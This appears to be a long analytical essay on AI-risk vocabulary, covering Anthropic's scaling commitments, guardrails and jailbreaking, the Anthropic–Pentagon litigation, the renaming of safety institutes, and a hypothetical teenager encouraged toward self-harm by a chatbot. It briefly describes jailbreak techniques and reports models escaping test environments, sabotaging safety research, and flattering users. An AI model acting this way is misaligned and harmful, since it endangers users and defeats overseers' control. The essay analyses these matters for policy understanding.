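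Others doubted that Anthropic would restrain itself. The day before its shares went on sale in November, critics published a statement on the risks the company was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement, so they are not neutral. The sale raised more than $81 billion. Anthropic now has many more investors who would lose money from a long pause, though it could also better afford one.

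OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. This is closer to the 2023 idea than a fixed wait is, because progress would depend on safeguards. Unlike the 2023 idea, the limits would bind several companies at once, which would partly solve Anthropic's collective action problem.

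The companies would need a common measure to know when a model had reached a limit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next fragment a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores mean better predictions. Anthropic had mentioned a closely related score in its 2023 policy as a way to track effective compute and decide when to test a model.

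Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit based on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model new skills without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. His objection resembles the complaint that training compute is a poor measure of risk.

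The proposals differ most in what has to happen before work can continue.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | When it could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 1.0, 2023 | Training of more capable models | Once the required protections were in place |
| Amodei's proposed law, 2026 | Using a much stronger model to help build the next | After perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own wait, 2026 | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | After 14 days |
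| OpenAI's proposed limits, 2026 | Development beyond an agreed level of ability | Once a company had shown adequate safeguards |
| Lifland's pause, 2026 | American AI research | After an international agreement, or if talks failed |

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause committed it to stop and to meet a condition before starting again. A promise to pace commits a company only to go more slowly than it otherwise would, and outsiders can rarely tell how fast that would have been. Setting a number of days helps, because evaluators inside the company could check whether it had waited 14 days much more easily than whether a model was close to ASL-4.

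But a fixed wait can be short compared with the work it interrupts. If a company trains a new frontier model every 20 weeks, a 14-day wait is a tenth of that time, while Amodei's proposed legal minimum would be between 43% and 64%. During Anthropic's wait, its researchers can keep using the previous model to help improve the next one. After the 14 days, they can use the new model too, whatever the safety tests have found, unless another rule prevents it.

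## What "guardrails" are and why safety engineers dispute the word

In products, "guardrails" means checks on what goes into a model and what comes out. Software developers would use the word for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers. Politicians use it for almost any rule about AI, including rules that no software could enforce. In 2026 both senses came up in a court fight between Anthropic and the US Defense Department.

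### From a request to a filtered answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a message that will trick a neighbor into revealing a bank password. A filter can check the request and block it before it reaches the model. If the request passes, the product's software adds standing instructions that the user doesn't see, such as an order not to help with fraud. The model then writes an answer, or refuses if it was trained to. Another filter checks the answer and may replace it with a warning. If the product is an agent that can send the message itself, one more check can block the sending.

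In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski describe guardrails as filters around a model and compare them to content moderation on social media. Some look for banned words, some detect hate speech or threats, and some block certain kinds of question. Developers like guardrails because they can add them without retraining the model, update them separately and use one set for many purposes.

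These filters run every time someone uses the system, so they have to be fast and cheap, and they often miss harm that depends on context. Bad medical advice may sound plausible and contain no banned word. A chatbot may treat some groups of customers worse than others even though each answer looks normal. Burt and colleagues therefore want companies to test and monitor their systems as well. All three work for Luminos.AI, an AI compliance company, so they have a commercial reason to say that filters aren't enough, but their examples are sound. Crude filters can also block too much. A filter that rejects every question containing "overdose" will block a nurse's question as well as a poisoner's.

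Others use the word more broadly. In *Guardrails*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson applies it to any rule that makes a language model less likely to invent things or repeat objectionable material from its training data. She writes that these rules add context that nudges the model towards acceptable answers, but "cannot guarantee success". The difference matters to anyone who wants a guardrail removed, because an engineer can switch off a separate filter but has to retrain a model that learned to refuse during training.

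The use of "guardrails" for a chatbot's checks became popular in 2023, though it is unclear who first used the word this way. Bryson recalls that guardrails on chatbots were "all the rage that year". In April, the chipmaker Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, open-source software that let developers add such checks to their own chatbots, for example to keep a customer service assistant from discussing the weather.

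People call getting around these checks "jailbreaking", a word already used for removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone. A user might jailbreak a model by asking it to play a character who has no rules, or by spreading a forbidden request over several innocent-looking questions. The word suggests that the restrictions confine people who would like to leave, whereas "guardrail" suggests that the same restrictions protect travelers.

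### Almost any rule

Lawyers wrote about guardrails in regulation before chatbots became popular. *Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 article by Coglianese and Crum, cites academics who used the word in 2020 and 2022 for other kinds of regulation. Coglianese and Crum think public attention to large language models then broadened its meaning to cover "virtually any proposal for AI governance". So the AI industry probably did not give politicians the word, though its products made it more familiar.

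In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate's Democratic majority leader, called for "government-imposed guardrails". In February 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren, criticizing private Medicare plans at a hearing, warned that without significant guardrails algorithms would "accelerate the problems that we've got". The consulting firm McKinsey used the word differently in November 2024, defining AI guardrails as systems that keep a company's AI tools in line with the company's own standards, policies and values. Guardrails of this kind enforce a company's own choices, which the guardrails Schumer called for could overrule.

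*Guardrails*, a 2024 book by Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, is about how societies guide people's decisions. The title misled even an expert, Bryson, who expected at least part of the book to be about chatbots when she agreed to review it. *Guardrails* stresses that guardrails are not walls, because people can climb over them or move them. Bryson agrees, and thinks it is very bad that companies, and sometimes governments, are increasingly turning limits into inflexible software.

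### Where the comparison with a road breaks down

In *AI Guardrails*, a December 2024 white paper from the University of York, the safety engineer John McDermid and colleagues asked whether the word "guardrails" oversimplifies how people can control the risks of AI. They focused mainly on general-purpose models, and looked to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways to control those risks.

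The comparison with a real guardrail fails in several ways. One is that engineers can see the drop beside a mountain road and put the rail in front of it, whereas a general-purpose model has no clear boundary between safe and harmful answers. The same answer about drug doses may help a nurse and harm someone in despair.

Nobody can measure how strong an AI guardrail is, either. Road engineers can test a rail by driving a car of known weight into it at a known speed and angle. AI developers can count how many attacks a filter stops, but they can learn little from that count about attacks nobody has tried, and people who want to get past the filter will look for such attacks.

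Using a model to guard a copy of itself creates another problem, because both can fail in the same way. A steel guardrail is just as strong when the driver falls asleep, but if a model wrongly describes a dose as safe, a copy checking its answer will probably make the same mistake.

A more detailed approach uses several layers of protection and ranks them by strength. Safety engineers generally trust a measure more if it doesn't depend on people or software behaving well. A hospital that wants a chatbot to suggest drug doses could start by keeping it disconnected from the pumps that deliver the drugs. If the hospital needs the connection, it could put a mechanical limit on the pumps. A second model that checks the chatbot's suggestions would be a weaker layer, and a warning on the screen would be weaker still.

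The benefit of several layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose the chatbot suggests a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers, the checking model misses one in ten of these, and the pump's limit fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, a patient gets a dangerous dose once in a million answers (1,000 × 10 × 100). If the checking model is a copy of the chatbot and makes all the same mistakes, it catches nothing, and the rate rises to once in 100,000. The hospital could say it has two guardrails in either case.

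Staff at dxw, a British digital agency, debated the word in *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?*. Those who wanted to drop it pointed out that a guardrail may be only a polite instruction to the model, and that clients may not realise harm is possible until an AI deletes a live database. Their colleagues replied that physical guardrails also fail, sometimes from unreported corrosion, and that it was too late to change a word everyone already used. The reply has some merit, but a model that checks its own copy is a weak safeguard whatever developers call it.

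### Leashes and prohibitions

Coglianese, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, and Crum, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, object to the political sense of "guardrails." They say the word suggests fixed rules that keep a technology on a known path, but AI has too many uses and changes too fast for a regulator to know every path in advance. For instance, if a law forbade developers to use data on race, a model could still discriminate by postal code, which often correlates with race. The law might even stop developers from checking for this discrimination.

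They also point out that a guardrail works unattended once it is installed, while AI needs continual supervision. They prefer the term "leashes", because a leash lets a dog explore while someone keeps hold of it. By this they mean management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to identify the risks of its own system, plan how to control them, carry out the plan, check the results and revise the plan. Regulators or outside auditors then inspect this work. A more dangerous system would need a stronger leash, such as more frequent monitoring or official approval of the plan.

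This approach has had some success. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and less foodborne illness after similar rules took effect for food companies. They concede that companies may treat the planning as a formality if nobody audits them.

One of Coglianese and Crum's examples shows another weakness of the leash, which doesn't help much if the person holding it isn't paying attention. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plans might have led to more testing at night. But the car already had a human supervisor, who was allegedly watching television on her phone.

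Some uses of AI also seem to need a fixed prohibition. The EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of citizen scoring, and lawmakers could write that ban without predicting how AI would develop, because it covers something people do with AI, whatever the method. Under a purely management-based law, as under the EU's earlier guidelines, the company selling the software would judge its own product. It would be the wrong judge if, as Coglianese and Crum themselves say is possible, it had harmful goals and its AI followed them, like a dog whose owner has trained it to bite.

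Coglianese and Crum accept part of this. They describe the EU's bans as guardrails and say that targeted rules can work alongside a leash. They would also consider requiring chatbots to give crisis hotline details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves, and they think an AI braking system should pass the same test as any other brakes. They argue convincingly against fixed rules as the main way to regulate AI, but give little reason to avoid them where lawmakers can name the unacceptable use.

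Anthropic wrote, checked and revised its own scaling policy, and it loosened the policy considerably by dropping its promise to pause.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to require that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

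"We want guardrails," the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, says in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*, but he wants them "tuned for military applications". In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, he argues that Congress, the president and government agencies should make the rules, and that no company should add policies of its own.

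On February 26, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop the two limits, which he called "safeguards". He used "guardrails" only for protections that fully autonomous weapons would need and that "don't exist today". He didn't think "lawful" was a sufficient limit, because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

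A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that work without human involvement, as quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. So in public the two sides disagreed less about these uses than about who had the right to forbid them. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and the company challenged him in two courts.

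A limit in a contract is a promise by the customer, and it can't make software stop in the middle of a battle. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a July 30 hearing in San Francisco, reports that the government's lawyers emphasized a different danger. They argued that Anthropic could build its moral views into Claude as undisclosed guardrails, and that the department would have to worry about this with each new version. As an example, they said a guardrail had stopped the CDC, the public health agency, from using Claude for a permitted purpose. Judge Rita Lin replied that the agency had been using the commercial model, which had restrictions.

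The government was reasonably concerned that a developer can train a model to refuse requests, and that a buyer can't take the model apart to check, as it could a rifle. Anthropic's lawyer answered that this is true of every company that makes such models, and that a saboteur would promise anything and would hardly take a public stand on usage limits. Calling both the contract terms and the trained refusals "guardrails" made it easier to treat an open disagreement about the terms as evidence of a hidden fault in the software.

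The courts reached different results. In August, Lin struck down one designation. Lin called the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

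Anthropic had told the appeals court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company still shaped Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department couldn't go on using old ones. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

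Civil liberties groups used the word in its political sense. In their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), the ACLU and CDT asked to address the importance of Anthropic's "advocacy for guardrails", which is a matter of free speech.

| Who used the word in 2026 | What "guardrails" meant | Who would control them |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, for the Pentagon | Limits that allow every lawful military use | The government, through law |
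| Amodei | Protections that autonomous weapons still lack | Left open, but with proper oversight |
| The government's lawyers | Refusals that a developer could hide in a model | The developer |
| ACLU and CDT | Rules on the use of AI, as a cause to argue for | Not specified |
| Defense News | Anthropic's two limits on use | Anthropic |

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch.

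### The road and its edges

Engineers put guardrails along a road after somebody has decided where the road will go. The word suggests that developers have already chosen the right direction and that only the edges need attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Within two weeks the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute published an article titled "Generative AI needs guardrails, not a pause", which Coglianese and Crum cite. Readers who accept guardrails as the alternative to a pause have agreed, before discussing any rules, that development should continue.

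The argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon also covered only a small part of the military's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* describes the company's limits as "two narrow exceptions" to its support for all lawful national security uses. Amodei wrote that the military was already using Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and neither side questioned whether a chatbot that sometimes invents facts should help plan military operations.

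The effect is probably weaker in politics, where people also use "guardrails" for bans. Coglianese and Crum count Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and proposals to ban facial recognition as guardrails, though they add in a footnote that a complete ban on AI is more like a roadblock or a "do not enter" sign.

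## How governments replaced "safety" with "security"

Governments started taking the word "safety" out of the names of their AI bodies about a year before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began. On February 14, 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. On June 3, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The international summits also dropped the word. Britain called the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

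The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024, also dropped "safety" from its name when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Only the British institute's new name includes "security", and the other new names don't refer to danger.

### Vance in Paris

US Vice President J. D. Vance made the political case against "safety" at the Paris summit on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes his best-known line, that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He said countries would win it by building things such as power plants and chip factories.

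Vance also warned that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he argued, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. He promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and not become a tool for censorship. Critics of "frontier AI" have a similar suspicion of dominant companies, but most of them want stricter rules, while Vance wanted fewer.

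Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at a security conference in Munich. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle sounded much like Vance. American influence is plausible, but the announcement included a new research team and work with several government agencies, so officials had probably begun preparing it before Vance spoke.

### What Britain's institute dropped and added

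The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and started with a broad remit. UK ministers promised in a November 2023 press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control over AI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for testing: abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. It also stated that both safety and security were in scope.

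The AI Safety Institute acted on the social part of this remit. By early 2024, it had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. It also published two case studies of its testing, covering misuse and bias, according to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*.

The UK government explained the institute's new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ministers wanted the name to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, and hoped that a clearer focus would increase public confidence in AI and encourage its use across the economy. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

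| Risk | Remit in 2023 | Announcements in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Included | Included, as the main examples |
| Loss of human control | One of four areas for testing | Kept, as risks "from the models themselves" |
| Bias and discrimination | Included under societal impacts | No longer a focus |
| Psychological harm and loss of privacy | Included under societal impacts | Not mentioned |
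| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not listed | Added, with a new criminal misuse team |

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. That may be true of most of its work, but its 2023 remit also covered bias. Either the institute had been working on bias and would now stop, or it had never done much of what the remit described.

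Freedom of speech was not in the 2023 remit, so ministers could not have dropped it. But the remit did include disinformation and trust in institutions, and people who distrust the government may see research on those subjects as a step towards censorship. Ministers were probably trying to reassure them.

In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports solutions to bias and discrimination. But the institute could test companies' models before release, and Kyle did not say that either programme would do this.

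The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that experts worried the government was "pivoting away from ‘safety’ towards ‘national security’". One critic was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had wanted a broad definition of AI safety.

The institute's research seems to have changed less than its name. In spring 2026 AISI, which kept its initials, published tests of how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks and a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Both subjects suit a security institute. But its Human Influence team also reported in a paper on sycophancy that the phrasing of a request affects how much a model flatters its user, and a partnership with Microsoft included research on how well society can withstand AI's effects.

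Research on chatbots that flatter lonely teenagers concerns neither crime nor military threats, so some of the institute's older work on society survived. None of these four publications was about bias, which is consistent with the announcement, but four are too few to prove that the institute has stopped studying it.

AI companies seem to have followed the government's change of vocabulary rather than caused it. In the 2023 press release, Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed "independent evaluations across the spectrum of risks". In the 2025 release, which also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, he spoke of "secure deployment". Companies usually write such quotations to suit the occasion, so the quotations are weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted.

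### The American institute

In 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said the American institute would work for the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of advanced AI. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, changed the institute and gave his reasons in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

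The complaint about limits is puzzling, because the institute belonged to NIST, whose AI standards are voluntary. CAISI stayed at NIST and kept making voluntary testing agreements with developers. Its new instructions were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for backdoors in the AI systems of America's adversaries. CAISI would also be industry's main contact in the government and help protect American technology from "burdensome" regulation abroad.

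The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the new name. A tester can show that a model finds software flaws, but it is much harder to show in advance that a future model will escape human control. Discrimination is also fairly easy to demonstrate, but Lutnick's statement didn't mention it, so ease of demonstration can't have been the only criterion.

Carvao (2025) considers the renaming a real change of priorities, from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presents it as a continuation of the institute's core mission, with support from both parties. The testing did continue, as Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) predicted, but Carvao is right about the added priorities. The office looks for faults in companies' models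 and now also defends those companies against foreign regulators, and these two jobs can conflict.

### Did developers make "safety" easy to dismiss?

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, blame AI developers for part of this. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found the analysis of nuclear risks, for the engineers' principle that society decides how much risk to accept. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should calculate the risks and leave the decision to others. He suggested that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the risks of everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people.

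Engineers can turn a limit like this into a requirement for each protective system, such as an emergency shutdown system, by assigning it one of four "safety integrity levels". A system at the lowest level may fail, on average, between 1% and 10% of the times it has to act, and one at the highest level between 0.001% and 0.01%.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers adopted the engineers' terms without this precision, a practice they call "safety revisionism". A developer may claim that its model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or giving an acceptable failure rate. Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set a target, whereas engineers use one to show that a system meets a target set beforehand.

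They use the same argument to explain Vance's speech. Vance dismissed safety and then asked for "reliable power plants", which depend on safety engineering. They argue that he could treat safety as hand-wringing because developers had come to use the word for alignment and for speculation about what models might do.

Khlaaf and Myers West think the loose vocabulary also weakens military testing. The US Defense Department's Task Force Lima, which had to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defense, looked at their capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice. Its work ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. A model's score on general puzzles is little evidence of whether it can tell a military target from a school bus.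 The Navy's chief information officer had already warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

They don't think "security" can replace "safety", because the two depend on each other. If an enemy tampers with the data used to train a targeting system, that security breach may lead soldiers to fire at the wrong people. The AI Now Institute made a related objection to the British renaming. It saw the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of models that are vulnerable to cyberattack.

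The argument about testing is convincing, but the explanation of Vance's speech is less so. Khlaaf and Myers West show that Vance's remark makes little sense in engineering terms, but not that developers' language led him to make it. He also objected to regulation and censorship, and a politician with those views might have resisted strict engineering limits too. The two researchers also do not show that the change in vocabulary caused the Defense Department to test less strictly. The department may simply have wanted the technology quickly, and Khlaaf and Myers West emphasize the pressure of a supposed arms race with China.

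### "Super Intelligence" and the accord

President Trump's order of September 29, 2026, renamed AI "Super Intelligence" but gave AI companies no new duties. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that agencies must use the new term in letters, reports, websites and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are. If a 2025 contract requires a supplier to report its uses of "artificial intelligence", the supplier must still report them.

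The order keeps the old term's legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, and so would include a spam filter. People who worry about catastrophic risk therefore lose "superintelligence" as a useful word. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in December to ban superintelligence. In the administration's vocabulary, that ban would apply to every system the definition covers.

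The new name could still lead to new duties. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). If Congress adopted a different definition, existing laws might cover more systems or fewer. In a post that Giella quotes, however, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote that Congress would use the new term only for models that had reached or nearly reached real superintelligence.

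On the same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which dealt with what companies do. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

- the developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keeps them from hacking other systems
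- an internal team checks that these controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator checks them too
- an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems

Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. The accord imposes no legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

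| Change | Effect on stated priorities | Effect on companies' duties |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute, February 2025 | Bias dropped, fraud and child sexual abuse added | None; the institute is not a regulator |
| US institute, June 2025 | Support for American industry added | None; testing agreements stayed voluntary |
| "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | None | None, unless Congress changes the law |
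| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits added | New promises by six companies, not legally binding |

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. But "safety" was again an acceptable word at the White House. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, sat beside Trump and said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Either the administration no longer disliked the word, or its real objection had been to rules.

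### What "security" gains and what it leaves out

Supporters of the word "security" can point to an order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order encourages developers of advanced models to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

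The Trump administration, which had rescinded Biden's testing requirements, came to support early government access to models, although it only requested that access. The British and American institutes also both survived changes of government, from Conservative to Labour and from Biden to Trump. The word "security" may have helped, but so may the evidence that by 2026 models were finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, which would have worried a government whatever it called the problem.

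Critics are right that some present harms lost their place on the agenda, but governments also added others. Britain's institute, for example, created a team to study fraud and the sexual abuse of children, which are both happening now. As with bioweapons and cyberattacks, someone commits these harms deliberately. "Security" suggests protection against an enemy, so it poorly describes the problem of a hiring program that rejects women when nobody intended it to.

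Loss of control can count as a security problem if people treat the AI itself as the enemy. Gekker and colleagues do this in their agenda for "AI security", which includes defenses against AI agents that attack the systems they run on. The experts they consulted ranked one task as most important: a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Discrimination and mental health are not among the experts' ten most important priorities or their ten most cost-effective ones. The experts were asked about security, so the lists reflect what they associate with that word, not how much they care about other harms.

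British ministers chose to give up the work on bias and said so in the announcement. The new name alone did not force them to, since research on sycophancy continued under it and they could have kept tests for discrimination too. But a body with "safety" in its name would have found the decision harder to explain.

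## What the terms have in common and what has been measured

AI companies coined few of the terms in the debate over AI risk, but most of the terms changed meaning once companies or governments had a use for them.

| Term | First users | Who changed the meaning | Risks brought in | Risks left out or made less prominent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety engineers | Extinction-risk researchers from 2000, then companies' trust-and-safety teams | Extinction, offensive output, effects on mood | Bias and privacy, which AI safety researchers often treat as marginal |
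| Alignment | Academics and MIRI, mainly from 2014 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2021–22 | Unhelpful, false or offensive answers from chatbots | Whether a very capable system would accept correction |
| Trustworthy AI | Unknown, though the US Defense Department had criteria for "trusted" computers in 1983 | The European Union's expert group, 2018–19 | Discrimination, loss of privacy, lack of human oversight | Long-term risks, until the AI Act of 2024 |
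| Red teaming | The US military, 1960s | Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic, 2022 | Offensive text, leaked private data | Failures of organizations, harms that build up slowly |
| Frontier AI | News writers, by 2018 | Researchers from OpenAI, nonprofits and universities, 2023, then companies and governments | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Harms from less advanced systems, and later disinformation |
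| Responsible scaling | ARC Evals and Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2026 | Catastrophic misuse, automated AI research | Bias, misinformation, persuasion |
| Guardrails | Road engineers, then writers on regulation | Software developers and politicians, 2023 | Invented or harmful answers; in politics, almost any risk | Harms that a filter can't see in a single answer |
| Security | Defense and computer specialists | The British and American governments, 2025 | In Britain, fraud and child sexual abuse | Bias |

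A risk excluded under one term may still be included under another. Britain's security institute dropped bias, for example, while the European guidelines on trustworthy AI make fairness a requirement. Of these terms, only "responsible scaling" had an AI company among its first users, and governments did more than companies to change "trustworthy AI" and "security".

### One incident under every term

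Suppose a lonely 15-year-old boy talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night for four months. The developer trained it partly on users' ratings, and it tends to agree with whatever he tells it. When he says he wants to hurt himself, it sympathizes, and after some weeks it encourages him. He is badly injured. The boy is invented, but *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) cites an August 2025 *Guardian* report on a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The suit claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged him for months.

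A safety engineer would count the injury as harm, but would call the chatbot unsafe only if the risk was higher than society accepts. Developers rarely publish a figure for that. A trust-and-safety team would see a clear failure, since self-harm is one of its standard categories. Any research that aims to prevent such injuries is AI safety research under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor, but not under the Catastrophic Conception they criticize, because one boy's injury is not a catastrophe.

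Whether the chatbot was misaligned depends on whose wishes count. It plainly wasn't "harmless", so it fails Anthropic's test from 2021. If alignment means following the user's intentions, the answer is less clear, because the boy may have asked for encouragement. OpenAI's researchers, however, counted avoiding harm among a user's unstated intentions. If alignment means trying to do what the operator wants, and the operator wanted long conversations, the chatbot was aligned. MIRI's definition from 2014 doesn't apply, because it concerned systems smarter than humans.

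The chatbot is not trustworthy under the American standards agency's definition, by which a safe system does not endanger health. People who prefer "responsible AI", in Andrew Ng's sense, would blame the application and hold the business that built it responsible.

Red teamers would record the chatbot's encouragement as a successful attack if they saw it. But crowdworkers' red-teaming sessions are short, and this chatbot took months to reach that point. A developer would probably say the guardrails had failed. A filter might catch an explicit suggestion of self-harm and still let through a hundred mildly worded messages telling the boy that nobody else understands him.

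The case falls outside "frontier AI" as California's SB 53 uses the term. The law's threshold for deaths and injuries is more than 50 victims in a single incident, but a chatbot that encouraged 60 teenagers would do so in 60 separate conversations. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for this kind of harm either.

Silva and Oduro (2026) found in *Whose Safety?* that most other companies' frameworks also concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with two exceptions. Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Nvidia refers such cases to an ethics committee. Cohere's covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", which seems to include the boy.

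"Security" fits the case badly because nobody attacked anyone, though Britain's AI Security Institute has studied chatbots that flatter their users.

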